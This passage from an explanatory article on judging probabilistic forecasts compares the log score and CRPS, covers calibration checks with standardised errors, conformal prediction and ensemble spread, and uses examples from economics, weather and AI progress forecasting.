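| Zero | Infinite | 0.234σ | 11.8σ |
| A quarter of the true one | 6.11 | 0.117σ | 5.8σ |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.046σ | 2.1σ |
| Double | 0.32 | 0.092σ | 2.5σ |
| Four times | 0.92 | 0.469σ | 9.0σ |

For a normal forecast with the correct centre, halving the right standard deviation worsens the expected log score by 0.81, while doubling it worsens the score by 0.32. Under the CRPS, doubling does more harm than halving, worsening the expected score by 0.092σ compared with 0.046σ.

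The reversal occurs because the scores behave differently when s is very small or very large. As s shrinks to zero, draws from the forecast converge on the centre, so the CRPS approaches the absolute error, |y − μ|. Even a forecaster who claims complete certainty has an expected CRPS of only 0.80σ, against 0.56σ for the correct forecast. The log score instead grows without limit, because z²/2 grows in proportion to 1/s² while ln s falls much more slowly. For very wide forecasts, the CRPS grows in proportion to s, but the log score grows only in proportion to ln s.

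Because of this leniency, the CRPS can rank a claim of certainty above a forecast whose standard deviation is too large. If sales have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, a point forecast of 100 has an expected CRPS of 4.0, while B's forecast, with a standard deviation four times too large, has an expected CRPS of 5.2. The two forecasts would have the same expected score if B's standard deviation were about 2.8 times too large.

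Under the CRPS, stating double the true standard deviation adds exactly twice the penalty of stating half of it, and the reason doesn't depend on the normal curve. Lindgren shows that the extra penalty is the squared gap between the stated and true cumulative distributions, added up over all possible values. This is the same whichever distribution is the true one, so stating 5 when the truth is 10 adds the same penalty as stating 10 when the truth is 5. Stating 20 when the truth is 10 is the same mistake as stating 10 when the truth is 5, but at twice the scale, so it adds twice the penalty.

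Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the CRPS gives the narrower of two such forecasts a better score for any shape of distribution. The log score penalises a forecast that is too narrow more than one that is too wide for normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, among others, but does the reverse for the inverse gamma distribution.

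*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) concludes instead that the CRPS penalises errors towards more and less uncertainty equally. The two results are compatible because they compare different errors. Machete considers equal and opposite errors in the probabilities, which halving and doubling a standard deviation don't produce. If an event has a true probability of 80%, forecasts of 90% and 70% both add 0.01 to the expected squared error, but they add 0.044 and 0.026 to the expected log score. The CRPS sums squared errors of this kind over every possible threshold, so equal and opposite errors receive the same penalty.

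### Choosing a rule

Every strictly proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score. But two such rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasts differently, and real forecasts are always imperfect.

Buchweitz and colleagues ranked forecasters of deaths in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub and of retail sales in the M5 Uncertainty Competition. In both, forecasters with relatively narrow distributions generally ranked no higher under the log score than under the CRPS, and those with relatively wide ones generally ranked no lower. Among the leading Covid forecasters, the hub's combined forecast came first under both scores, but the forecaster ranked sixth under the log score came second under the CRPS.

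The choice of scoring rule also affects how far analysts widen a forecast. Gneiting and Raftery examined 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000, each based on five runs of a weather model with different starting conditions. They centred a normal distribution on the average of the five runs and set its standard deviation to that of the runs multiplied by a constant factor. They then looked for the factor that gave the best average score.

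| Criterion | Best factor |
|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.62 |
| 90% interval score | 1.72 |
| Correct coverage of 50% intervals | 1.78 |
| Correct coverage of 90% intervals | 2.11 |
| Log score | 2.41 |

All five factors are above 1, so the original spread was too small by every criterion. The factor with the best CRPS leaves both sets of intervals too narrow, while the one with the best log score makes both too wide. Gneiting and Raftery attribute the high log-score factor to cases in which the five runs nearly coincided. A few such cases with a large error can outweigh thousands of ordinary forecasts. For example, if the runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 millibars and their average misses by 3, the z²/2 term is 112, and multiplying the spread by 2.41 reduces it to 19.

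They also tried two improper scores. One was the forecast probability of a pressure within 1 millibar of the outcome. The factors that scored best were 0.02 and 0.05, which would have put almost all of the forecast probability near a single value.

Critics of the log score object to letting a few forecasts decide a ranking, especially if the cause is a data error or a known fault. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out that the CRPS stays finite even when a forecast gave the outcome zero probability. The log score also depends only on the density at the outcome, so it gives no credit for putting probability nearby. This can even encourage false precision. If outcomes are whole numbers but forecasters state continuous densities, they can improve their log scores by putting extremely narrow spikes on the whole numbers. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened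 in a 2005 forecasting competition.

Machete defends the log score's severity, arguing that giving zero probability to something that can happen is a serious mistake and that a score that reveals it is useful. Machete recommends the log score for events such as drought, where understating a small probability could leave a country short of water. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* criticises the CRPS for the opposite fault, calling it "quite lenient towards extreme mispredictions".

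The choice should therefore depend on what a miss costs. If customers want 112 bagels, the baker from the earlier example loses $7.00 after trusting A and making 107, but only $1.80 after trusting B and making 130. If customers want 103, the baker loses $0.40 with A and $2.70 with B. These losses grow in proportion to the size of the miss, as the CRPS does for large misses, and are never infinite. The log score is a better guide when an outcome the forecast treated as nearly impossible could ruin the user.

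Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show that an average CRPS gives more weight to cases with large uncertainty. Suppose two methods forecast sales for a small shop and a large one, whose true standard deviations are 2 and 20. The first method gives half the true standard deviation for the small shop and the correct one for the large shop. The second is correct for the small shop and 25% too wide for the large one. Compared with correct forecasts for both shops, the first method adds 0.09 to the total expected CRPS and the second adds 0.16, so the first scores better. Under the log score they add 0.81 and 0.04, so the second scores much better.

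Weighting by size makes sense if the analyst cares about total units sold, but not if each shop matters equally. Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS, which divides the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome by the average distance between two draws, then adds half the logarithm of the distance between draws. For a normal forecast with the right centre, halving the standard deviation s then worsens the expected score by 0.23 and doubling it worsens the score by 0.14, whatever the size of the shop. Like the log score, the scaled CRPS penalises a forecast more for being too narrow than for being too wide, but its penalty for a miss grows with 1/s instead of 1/s².

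### Why one bad score proves little

When sales are 112, A's log score is 5.41, which is 1.31 worse than B's. A difference in log scores is the logarithm of a ratio of densities, so B's forecast gave sales of 112 a density 3.7 times as high as A's did. Gneiting and Raftery note that the total of such differences is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, a standard measure of how strongly data favour one model over another. Someone who first thought A's distribution was ten times as likely to be right as B's should still think it 2.7 times as likely after that week. If sales are 103 the next week, that week's evidence favours A by a factor of 3.4, which nearly cancels the evidence from the first week.

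Even if A's distribution is exactly right, A gets a worse log score than B about one week in twelve. If B's is exactly right, A gets the better score one week in three. Totals over several weeks are more reliable. If A's distribution is right, the chance that A's total is worse than B's falls to about 2% after four weeks.

A bad average score alone doesn't show whether a forecast's centre or its width is wrong. A's expected log score depends only on σ² + b², so it is 5.03 whether the centre is off by 10 and the true standard deviation is 5, or the centre is correct and the true standard deviation is 11.2. Moving the centre corrects the first error, and widening the forecast corrects the second.

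Small differences between forecasters take much longer to detect. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, in *Verification*, simulated several forecasters who estimated a distribution from past data and one who knew the true distribution. When the outcomes came from a skewed distribution, the forecaster who knew the true distribution ranked third by average CRPS after 1,000 forecasts. The log score gave the expected ranking in that sample, and all the scores agreed after a million forecasts. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend using several scoring rules and reporting confidence intervals for the averages.

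Lindgren advises calculating those intervals from the difference between two forecasters' scores on each outcome, because both scores depend on the same event. Suppose the true standard deviation is 5 and both forecasters have the right centre, but one states a standard deviation of 5 and the other states 6. The expected difference in their average log scores is only 0.03, which needs about 210 weekly forecasts to reach twice its standard error.

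## Judging from past results whether a forecaster's low spread is justified

An average score doesn't show whether a forecaster's centres or spreads are wrong, but an analyst can find out from the same forecasts and outcomes by calculating the standardised error of each forecast, z = (y − μ)/s, where y is the outcome, μ is the forecast's centre and s is its standard deviation. Dividing by s puts narrow and wide forecasts on one scale. An outcome 10 units above the centre gives z = 2 for forecaster A, whose s is 5, and z = 0.5 for forecaster B, whose s is 20.

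If the forecasts are right, the z values average about 0 and have a standard deviation of about 1. A mean well above 0 means that outcomes keep coming in higher than the forecaster expected. A standard deviation well above 1 means the stated spreads are too small, and one well below 1 means they are too large. The root mean square of z combines both kinds of error:

(root mean square of z)² = (mean of z)² + (standard deviation of z)²

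Suppose A forecasts the shop's sales for ten weeks, with a standard deviation of 5 every time.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 12 | 3 | −4 | 9 | 6 | −2 | 11 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| z | 2.4 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The standard deviation of z is 1.02, so A's spread is about right, but the mean of z is 1.0, so A's centres are about 5 units too low. The low centres explain why only seven of the ten outcomes fall inside A's 90% intervals and why the root mean square of z is 1.43. Both results could be mistaken for signs of overconfidence. Widening the forecasts to a standard deviation of 7.2 would improve the coverage, but so would adding 5 units to every forecast, which would let A keep a standard deviation of 5.

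### Bias or narrowness

Low coverage can come from a misplaced centre or from a spread that is too small. In the table below, outcomes are normally distributed, and the two forecasters have the same coverage.

| | Centre always one standard deviation too low | Spread too small by a factor of 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 74% | 74% |
| Outcomes above the interval | 26% | 13% |
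| Outcomes below the interval | 0.4% | 13% |
| Mean of z | 1 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of z | 1 | 1.47 |
| Root mean square of z | 1.41 | 1.47 |

The coverage and the root mean square can't tell these forecasters apart, but the mean of z can.

Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, examined forecasts for 1996 to 2015 from six sources, including the staff of the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office and two surveys of private forecasters. For the three-month US Treasury bill rate, forecast 13 quarters ahead, the root mean squared error was 2.63 percentage points. If the errors are normal, a band extending that far on either side of the forecast should contain about 68% of outcomes, with 16% above it and 16% below. It contained 55%, and the other 45% were all below it.

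The average error was −1.80 points, so bias accounts for nearly half of the mean squared error (1.80² out of 2.63²). Without the bias, the typical error would have been about 1.9 points. Reifschneider and Tulip recommend treating future forecasts as unbiased, because forecasters should learn from their mistakes. That assumption could justify a standard deviation of about 1.9 at this horizon, but a reader who doubts that the forecasters have learned should use one closer to 2.6.

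The mean of z reveals a bias only if the bias keeps the same direction. For the earlier forecaster whose centres were too high half the time and too low the other half, the mean of z is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.41, which is also what too narrow a spread could produce. Widening the spread is the right correction until someone works out what makes the forecasts too high or too low.

### How many forecasts it takes

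Even a calibrated forecaster's z values won't have a root mean square of exactly 1. For n independent normal forecasts, the sum of the squared z values follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, which gives the ranges below for the root mean square. The last two columns show how often the root mean square would exceed the top of the range if the stated standard deviation were too small.

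| Number of forecasts | Range for 95% of calibrated forecasters | Chance of detection if the spread should be 25% larger | Chance of detection if the spread should be doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 to 1.60 | 14% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.57 to 1.43 | 22% | 88% |
| 20 | 0.69 to 1.31 | 35% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 65% | over 99% |
| 100 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 89% | over 99% |

Ten forecasts are usually enough to show that a forecaster's spread should be twice as large, but reliably detecting a 25% error takes about a hundred. The 95% range for the mean of z extends 1.96/√n on either side of 0, which is 0.62 for ten forecasts and 0.20 for a hundred. A's mean of 1.0 after ten weeks is far outside the range for ten forecasts, which is fairly strong evidence of bias.

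Counting misses is less efficient, because it ignores how large each miss was. If the spread is too small by a factor of 1.47, the root mean square of ten z values exceeds 1.43 about half the time. An analyst who waits for four misses in ten 90% intervals will notice only about a quarter of the time. (Three misses won't do as a threshold, since a calibrated forecaster has three or more about 7% of the time.)

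*Use Normal Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends calculating the root mean square of the z values from the first forecasts onward, and gives an example with two forecasts. One predicted that Joe Biden would win 54% of the vote in 2020, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and he won 52%. The other predicted 15,000 Covid deaths in Denmark by 2022, with a standard deviation of 5,000, and there were 3,200. The z values are −0.67 and −2.36, and their root mean square is 1.73, so the post suggests widening future forecasts by 73%. It also warns that an estimate from two forecasts is very uncertain. A calibrated forecaster would get 1.73 or more about one time in twenty.

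When the questions are unrelated, the root mean square of the z values is usually more useful than their mean. Those z values have a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.85, which would suggest bias rather than narrowness if "too high" meant the same thing for votes as for deaths. The mean is informative when the questions share a direction, such as faster or slower economic growth than expected.

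All these ranges assume normal forecasts. If a forecaster states a fat-tailed distribution, an occasional z of 4 or 5 is unsurprising, but it can dominate the root mean square of a hundred forecasts. The post's remedy is to find the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome fell and use the z value for that percentile of a normal distribution. For example, the earlier fat-tailed forecast for the shop had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Sales of 160 are three standard deviations above the mean, but that forecast gave a 0.7% chance of higher sales. A normal distribution has 0.7% of its probability above z = 2.46, so the outcome's z is taken as 2.46 instead of 3.

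### What to conclude from one miss

People often want to judge a forecaster after a single bad week. Suppose A's stated spread is either right or half what it should be. For a normal forecast, the probability density of a given z is φ(z) if the spread is right and ½φ(z/2) if it should be doubled. The ratio of the second to the first is

½ exp(3z²/8)

In the week when sales came to 112, z was 2.4 and the ratio was 4.3, so the odds that A's spread should be doubled rise by that factor. Someone who had put that possibility at 10% should now put it at about a third, which means A's spread is still more likely to be right than wrong.

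Choosing a different amount of widening hardly strengthens the case that A's spread is too low. The spread that best fits z = 2.4 is 2.4 times as large as A's, and it gives a ratio of only 4.5. The same miss is also evidence that A's centre is misplaced. If the centre might be off by one standard deviation, with either direction equally likely, the miss raises the odds that it is off by a factor of 3.4, so one outcome can't show whether the problem is A's spread or A's centre.

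The evidence against A's stated spread grows quickly with the size of the miss. A miss of 4 standard deviations is about 200 times as likely under a normal distribution with twice A's spread as under A's own. At that size, however, the main alternatives to A's forecast are fat tails or a mistake in the data. Outcomes within 1.36 standard deviations of the centre favour A's spread, but only slightly. If A's spread is right, it takes about five ordinary weeks to offset one miss of 2.4 standard deviations.

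How people came to notice the miss also matters. Among 60 calibrated forecasters, one will typically miss by 2.4 standard deviations or more in any given week. If that forecaster is the one people talk about, the factor of 4.3 is too high.

### Test the narrow forecasts separately

As Hamill's forecaster showed, a good overall record can hide overconfidence in the narrower forecasts. Suppose a forecaster has made 100 forecasts, 20 of them unusually narrow. Errors are typically 1.5 times as large as the stated spread implies in the narrow forecasts, and 17% smaller than it implies in the other 80. The root mean square of all 100 z values is almost exactly 1, and the 90% intervals cover 91% of outcomes. Among the narrow forecasts, the root mean square is 1.5 and coverage is 73%. For 20 calibrated forecasts, 95% of root mean squares are below 1.31, so testing the narrow forecasts separately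 reveals overconfidence that doesn't show up in the overall test.

We should expect this pattern in general because forecasters have to estimate their own uncertainty, and their estimates are sometimes too low or too high. Underestimates will be more common among the narrowest forecasts. For example, if the right standard deviation is 10 every week but the forecaster's estimate varies at random between 7 and 14, every forecast with a standard deviation below 10 is too narrow, and every one above 10 is too wide.

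A forecast should count as narrow if its standard deviation is low for that kind of question. A standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points is normal for a forecast of this month's unemployment rate but remarkably low for a forecast of the rate in three years. The analyst should choose the groups before looking at the results, because about one in twenty groups will fail a 5% test by chance.

### Misses with a common cause

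The sample sizes above assume that each outcome is a fresh test. Often one surprise affects many outcomes at once. If n values of z all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their mean is only as informative as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent values. With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. A mean z of 1.0 would then be unremarkable for a calibrated forecaster, although it would be overwhelming evidence of bias if the 20 outcomes were independent.

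Reifschneider and Tulip found that the errors of different economic forecasters typically had correlations of 0.85 to 0.98, because events such as the 2008 financial crisis surprised all of them. At a correlation of 0.9, six forecasters provide only as much evidence about bias as 1.1 independent ones. Long-range forecasts made in consecutive years also overlap. Twenty years contain only six full, separate three-year periods, so a table with dozens of long-range errors may hold only a handful of independent tests.

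In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that most of the wrong ones had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems.

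Todd predicted faster AI progress than most forecasters, and counts three results that fell within the stated intervals and two that didn't. In both misses, AI improved much faster than Todd predicted. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% a year before then.

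Two misses in five is weak evidence about Todd's spread, even if the outcomes were independent. If each interval was meant to have a 90% chance of containing the outcome, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least twice about 8% of the time. With 50% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would usually miss at least twice.

But the outcomes weren't independent. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster trend continued, so the two misses are closer to one piece of evidence than two. We would have learned little more about whether Todd is generally overconfident from dozens more forecasts about the same 18 months, and would learn much more from forecasts about periods with different surprises.

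Todd's explanation also suggests that a forecast centred between the two trends would have needed a high standard deviation. Suppose the slower trend leads to a score of 30% and the faster one to 90%, and each seems equally likely. The mean is 60%, but the outcome will be about 30 points from it whichever trend continues. A forecast centred at 60% is therefore reasonable only if its standard deviation is at least 30 points.

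The scoring date also matters, because Todd was writing in October about forecasts for the end of December. Benchmark records and the revenue of fast-growing companies mostly go up, so a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong months before its deadline, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion, which Todd thinks might be too optimistic, was still open. An early count will therefore overrepresent forecasts that were too low among the misses, although this can't explain a gap as large as the one between 32% and 94%.

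Forecasters did not all miss in the same direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantitative measures in *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of very fast progress, had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, close to the result of 40.7%. The same group was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. A common surprise tends to shift forecasters' errors in the same direction, but whether a given forecast ends up too high or too low also depends on where it was centred.

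### What to check before there are any outcomes

When a forecaster has no record, or the outcome won't be known for years, the best available check is to compare the stated standard deviation with the errors other people made when forecasting the same quantity equally far ahead.

The Federal Reserve has done this since 2007, publishing the root mean squared errors of past forecasts over a moving 20-year window alongside its policymakers' projections. The figures below, from Reifschneider and Tulip, are averages across forecasters, in percentage points, for forecasts made in the second quarter. The last column shows how much the outcomes varied from year to year.

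| | Error for the current year | Error for the next year | Error three years ahead | Standard deviation of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in real GDP | 1.40 | 2.06 | 2.15 | 1.8 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.39 | 1.26 | 2.01 | 1.8 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 0.72 | 1.95 | 2.67 | 2.2 |

Three years ahead, the errors are about as large as the variation in the outcomes, or larger, so the forecasts explained little or none of that variation. Inflation has a standard deviation of 1.0, so an economist who forecasts it three years ahead with a standard deviation of 0.5 is claiming to explain three-quarters of its variance (1 − 0.5²/1.0²), when experienced forecasters have explained almost none.

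That claim could still be true if the economist knows something those forecasters didn't. The Federal Reserve staff had such an advantage when forecasting the current year's inflation in the fourth quarter. They usually finished their forecast in mid-December, while the Survey of Professional Forecasters came out in November, so they had seen more of the year's data. Their root mean squared error was 0.07 points, compared with 0.47 for the survey, so a standard deviation about one-seventh as large was justified. For the following year's inflation, the extra data gave no advantage, and the staff's error was slightly larger than the survey's (1.03 against 0.95).

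A forecaster's claim to be more accurate than others is a less convincing reason for a low spread. Reifschneider and Tulip found that the errors of the six sources they compared typically differed by only one or two tenths of a percentage point. In almost 90% of their comparisons, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that all the forecasters were equally accurate.

By the earlier variance check, a standard deviation of 0.5 would also require the economist's central forecasts to have a standard deviation of about 0.87 (√(1.0² − 0.5²)). In *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse*, Steil and Schuster (2026) point out that Federal Reserve policymakers' median projections for inflation two and three years ahead are almost always 2%, the Fed's target. They read these projections as statements of intent. Whatever their purpose, projections that hardly change can't justify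 a spread smaller than inflation's usual variation around 2%.

Past errors are an imperfect benchmark. Using a 20-year window that includes 2008 amounts to assuming one such crisis every 20 years, and typical errors would be smaller if crises are rarer. The size of forecast errors also changes over time, and it fell substantially in the mid-1980s and rose again after 2007. Reifschneider and Tulip still prefer past errors to simulations from an economic model, partly because modellers design and fit their models with information that forecasters didn't have at the time, which makes the past look more predictable than it was.

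The Federal Reserve handles the problem by also asking its policymakers whether uncertainty is higher or lower than the historical average. In well over half of the projections published between late 2007 and the 2017 paper, most policymakers said that uncertainty about the economy was higher. A forecaster can go above or below the benchmark, but one who goes well below it without a track record or an obvious source of extra information is probably overconfident.

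### Rescaling

Once there are enough outcomes, the simplest correction is to multiply future standard deviations by the root mean square of past z values. If there is also a consistent bias, a better correction is to shift the centres by the average error and multiply by the standard deviation of z. The corrected standard deviations don't depend on the scale the forecaster started with. In the discussion below *Use Normal Predictions*, the post's author shows that if both stated standard deviations had been ten times as large, the root mean square would have been 0.17 instead of 1.73, and the corrected standard deviation for Danish deaths would still have been about 8,650.

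Full rescaling overcorrects when the record is short. A calibrated forecaster's first ten forecasts could by chance have a root mean square of 0.6, and cutting the spread by 40% in response would make later forecasts overconfident. A more cautious method is to add some imaginary forecasts with z² = 1 to the record. With ten of these, the factor for the vote and Covid forecasts falls from 1.73 to √((10 + 6.0)/12) ≈ 1.16, so the spread widens by 16% instead of 73%. The number of imaginary forecasts should reflect how much the analyst trusted the forecaster to begin with.

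Meteorologists use a more flexible version called ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS. If a set of model runs has mean X̄ and variance S², the corrected forecast is a normal distribution with

mean = a + bX̄ and variance = c + dS²

The meteorologist chooses a, b, c and d to give the best score on recent forecasts. The first two correct the centre and the last two correct the spread. The constant c stops the corrected variance from shrinking to nearly zero when the runs happen to agree closely.

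### Conformal prediction

Rescaling works well only if the errors have roughly the shape that the method assumes. Conformal prediction avoids that assumption by adjusting the intervals until they contain the right share of outcomes. In the online version, the forecaster adds a margin c to both ends of each interval and updates it after every outcome. For 90% intervals, with a step size η:

- after a miss, c rises by 0.9η
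- after a hit, c falls by 0.1η

If A uses a step of 2 units, the week with sales of 112 adds 1.8 units to each end of the next interval. Nine hits in a row would then remove this addition. The margin can also become negative, which narrows intervals that are too wide.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T forecasts,

share of misses = 10% + (change in c)/(ηT)

If the outcomes have a limited range, c can't grow forever, because a wide enough interval never misses. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the distribution of outcomes and even if it keeps changing. But if sales always stay within a range of 200 units, a step of 2 guarantees only that the share of misses will be within about 10 percentage points of the target after 1,000 weeks. In practice, the share usually gets that close much sooner.

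Asch, Rossellini and colleagues applied this method to three leading weather models in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (June 2026). GenCast (Google DeepMind) and AIFS-ENS (European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts) are AI models, while NeuralGCM (Google) combines AI with conventional physics. Each produces a set of 25 to 56 possible forecasts. Asch and colleagues took 90% intervals from these sets for temperature and rainfall around the world from 2022 to 2024 and counted how often the actual weather fell inside them.

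In most cases the original intervals covered too few outcomes, although NeuralGCM's rainfall intervals covered too many at targets below 90%. Asch and colleagues argue that running the models more times wouldn't solve this, because the models' faults would remain. On average, the conformal intervals covered almost exactly the right share of outcomes at every target level they tried, for forecasts from 1 to 15 days ahead. EMOS also generally improved coverage, but not as much. Asch and colleagues say that EMOS might have compared better if they had searched more carefully for its settings.

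The ratio of spread to error generally improved as well, while the CRPS hardly changed, which is unsurprising because it is not very sensitive to errors in spread. For a normal forecast with the right centre, a standard deviation that is 20% too small reduces the coverage of 90% intervals to 81% but worsens the expected CRPS by only about 1%. A model can therefore have an excellent CRPS and still be noticeably overconfident.

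### What an average guarantee leaves out

Asch and colleagues also measured coverage on extreme days, when the temperature or rainfall was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. Coverage was worse on these days for all three models. The conformal correction partly fixed this for temperature but made only a marginal difference for rainfall. The correction's guarantee is for coverage over all days together, so it doesn't apply to extreme days alone.

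Some of that shortfall would appear even if the forecasts were perfect. Choosing days because the outcome was extreme also selects days when the outcome was further from the forecast than usual. In the earlier simulation of four forecasters, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals cover 90% of all outcomes but only about 60% of those above the 95th percentile. A fairer test would choose days when the model predicted extreme weather, which are known in advance. Poor coverage on extreme days doesn't prove overconfidence, though it is still a problem for people who need warnings.

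A forecaster can also reach the intended average coverage without giving any useful information. One who states an unlimited range nine weeks out of ten and an empty range in the tenth has exactly 90% coverage.

A coverage guarantee doesn't correct a wrong centre, and this is the limit that matters most when judging a narrow forecast. In the earlier example, sales have a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 5, while A keeps forecasting 100 with the same standard deviation. Conformal prediction will widen A's interval from 92–108 to about 84–116. The new interval covers 90% of outcomes, but it is twice as wide as it needs to be, and every outcome it misses is above it. An interval centred on 110 would run from 102 to 118. The conformal correction improves the average interval score from 77 to 38, whereas correcting the centre would improve it to 21.

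Asch and colleagues acknowledge that their method corrects only the spread, and suggest correcting bias at the same time or using separate margins for the two ends of the interval. With separate margins, A's lower end would rise if too few outcomes fell below it, and the upper end would rise if too many fell above it, until the interval was in roughly the right place.

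## Ensemble spread and forecast error in weather prediction

Weather services usually get their predictive distributions from ensembles, which are sets of model runs that forecast the same period. Meteorologists treat the runs, called members, as draws from one predictive distribution. The average of the members is the forecast's centre, and their standard deviation is its spread.

The members differ because forecasters vary the starting conditions, the model or both. Roulston (2005) describes this as an attempt to estimate how much errors in the initial state or the model affect the forecast. In a physics-based model, forecasters slightly alter the starting temperatures, winds and pressures, and can also add random changes to the physics during the run. Many AI models turn random noise into a forecast, so each new sample of noise produces a new member.

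Small differences between ensemble members grow quickly in some weather patterns and slowly in others. If 50 runs still agree after five days, the errors that forecasters allowed for evidently don't matter much in that situation, so meteorologists treat a low spread as a reason for confidence. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* contrasts ensembles, which can estimate the likely error of each forecast separately, with statistical models that assume the same noise in every forecast. But members can also agree because the forecasters left out an important source of error.

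### What the spread should equal

Rodwell, in slides on ensemble forecasting, describes a reliable system as one in which the real weather is indistinguishable from another ensemble member. Formally, the real weather and the members are exchangeable, which means that swapping the real weather with any member leaves all the joint probabilities unchanged.

Suppose an ensemble has n members, X₁ to Xₙ, with average X̄, and the truth is Y. Over many days, every member has the same mean and variance V, and any two members have covariance C, which measures how much they rise and fall together. If the truth is exchangeable with the members, Y has the same mean and variance as they do, and covariance C with each of them.

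The average squared difference between two members is 2V − 2C. The variance within an ensemble (the sum of squared distances from X̄, divided by n − 1) is on average half of that, V − C. The ensemble mean has variance V/n + (n − 1)C/n and covariance C with the truth, so its expected squared error is

E[(X̄ − Y)²] = V/n + (n − 1)C/n + V − 2C = ((n + 1)/n) × (V − C)

If ensemble members are exchangeable with the truth, the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is (n + 1)/n times the average ensemble variance. The factor exceeds 1 because the average of n members only approximates the centre of the distribution they come from. This raises the typical error by 1% for 50 members and by 15% for three.

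The spread-error ratio compares the two sides. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on Google DeepMind's weather model, defines it as

√((n + 1)/n) × spread / root mean squared error of the ensemble mean

where the spread is the square root of the average ensemble variance. A ratio below 1 suggests that the ensemble is too narrow, and a ratio above 1 that it is too wide, as long as any bias in the centre is small.

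Places with large errors dominate the ratio because it averages variances. Suppose the right standard deviation is 10 in one place and 1 in another, and an ensemble gives 11 and 0.6. The ratio is 1.10, so the ensemble looks slightly too wide. But its 90% intervals cover only about 80% of outcomes across the two places.

### The rank histogram

An analyst can also sort the members from lowest to highest and note where the truth falls among them. With n members, the truth can fall in n + 1 positions, which are equally likely if the truth and the members are exchangeable. The rank histogram shows how often the truth falls in each position. A U shape, a hump and a slope mean the same as they do in a PIT histogram.

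Even if an ensemble is perfect, the truth should sometimes fall outside its range. This happens 2/11 of the time, or 18%, with 10 members and 4% of the time with 50. A temperature outside the range of 10 runs is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence.

### Why low spread predicts small errors only loosely

A correct standard deviation gives the typical size of an error, but individual errors vary a lot. If one day's forecast has half the spread of another's, and both are normal and correct, the narrower forecast has the larger error 30% of the time. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) concludes that a forecast of uncertainty based on spread should itself be probabilistic.

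The correlation between spread and the size of the error therefore has a limit. Let s be the spread on a given day, and let the error be s × z, where z is a standard normal variable independent of s. The average of |z| is a = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. If s has mean m and standard deviation cm, then

- the covariance of s and |error| is a × Var(s) = ac²m²
- the variance of |error| is E[s²] − a²m² = m²(1 + c² − a²)

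Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = ac / √(c² + 1 − a²) ≈ 0.80c / √(c² + 0.36)

| Variation in spread, as a share of its mean | Correlation between spread and absolute error |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 30% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.51 |
| 100% | 0.68 |
| Upper limit | 0.80 |

For perfectly calibrated normal forecasts, the correlation between spread and absolute error is zero if the spread never varies, about 0.36 if the standard deviation of the spread is 30% of its mean, and never above 0.80. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence against an ensemble. Economists whose stated standard deviations hardly change will likewise show almost no correlation, even if those standard deviations are right.

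In *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, Whitaker and Loughe (1998) write that spread should be most useful for predicting errors when it is unusually large or small. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* compares the observed correlation between spread and error with the highest value a perfect ensemble could achieve, which is fairer than comparing it with 1.

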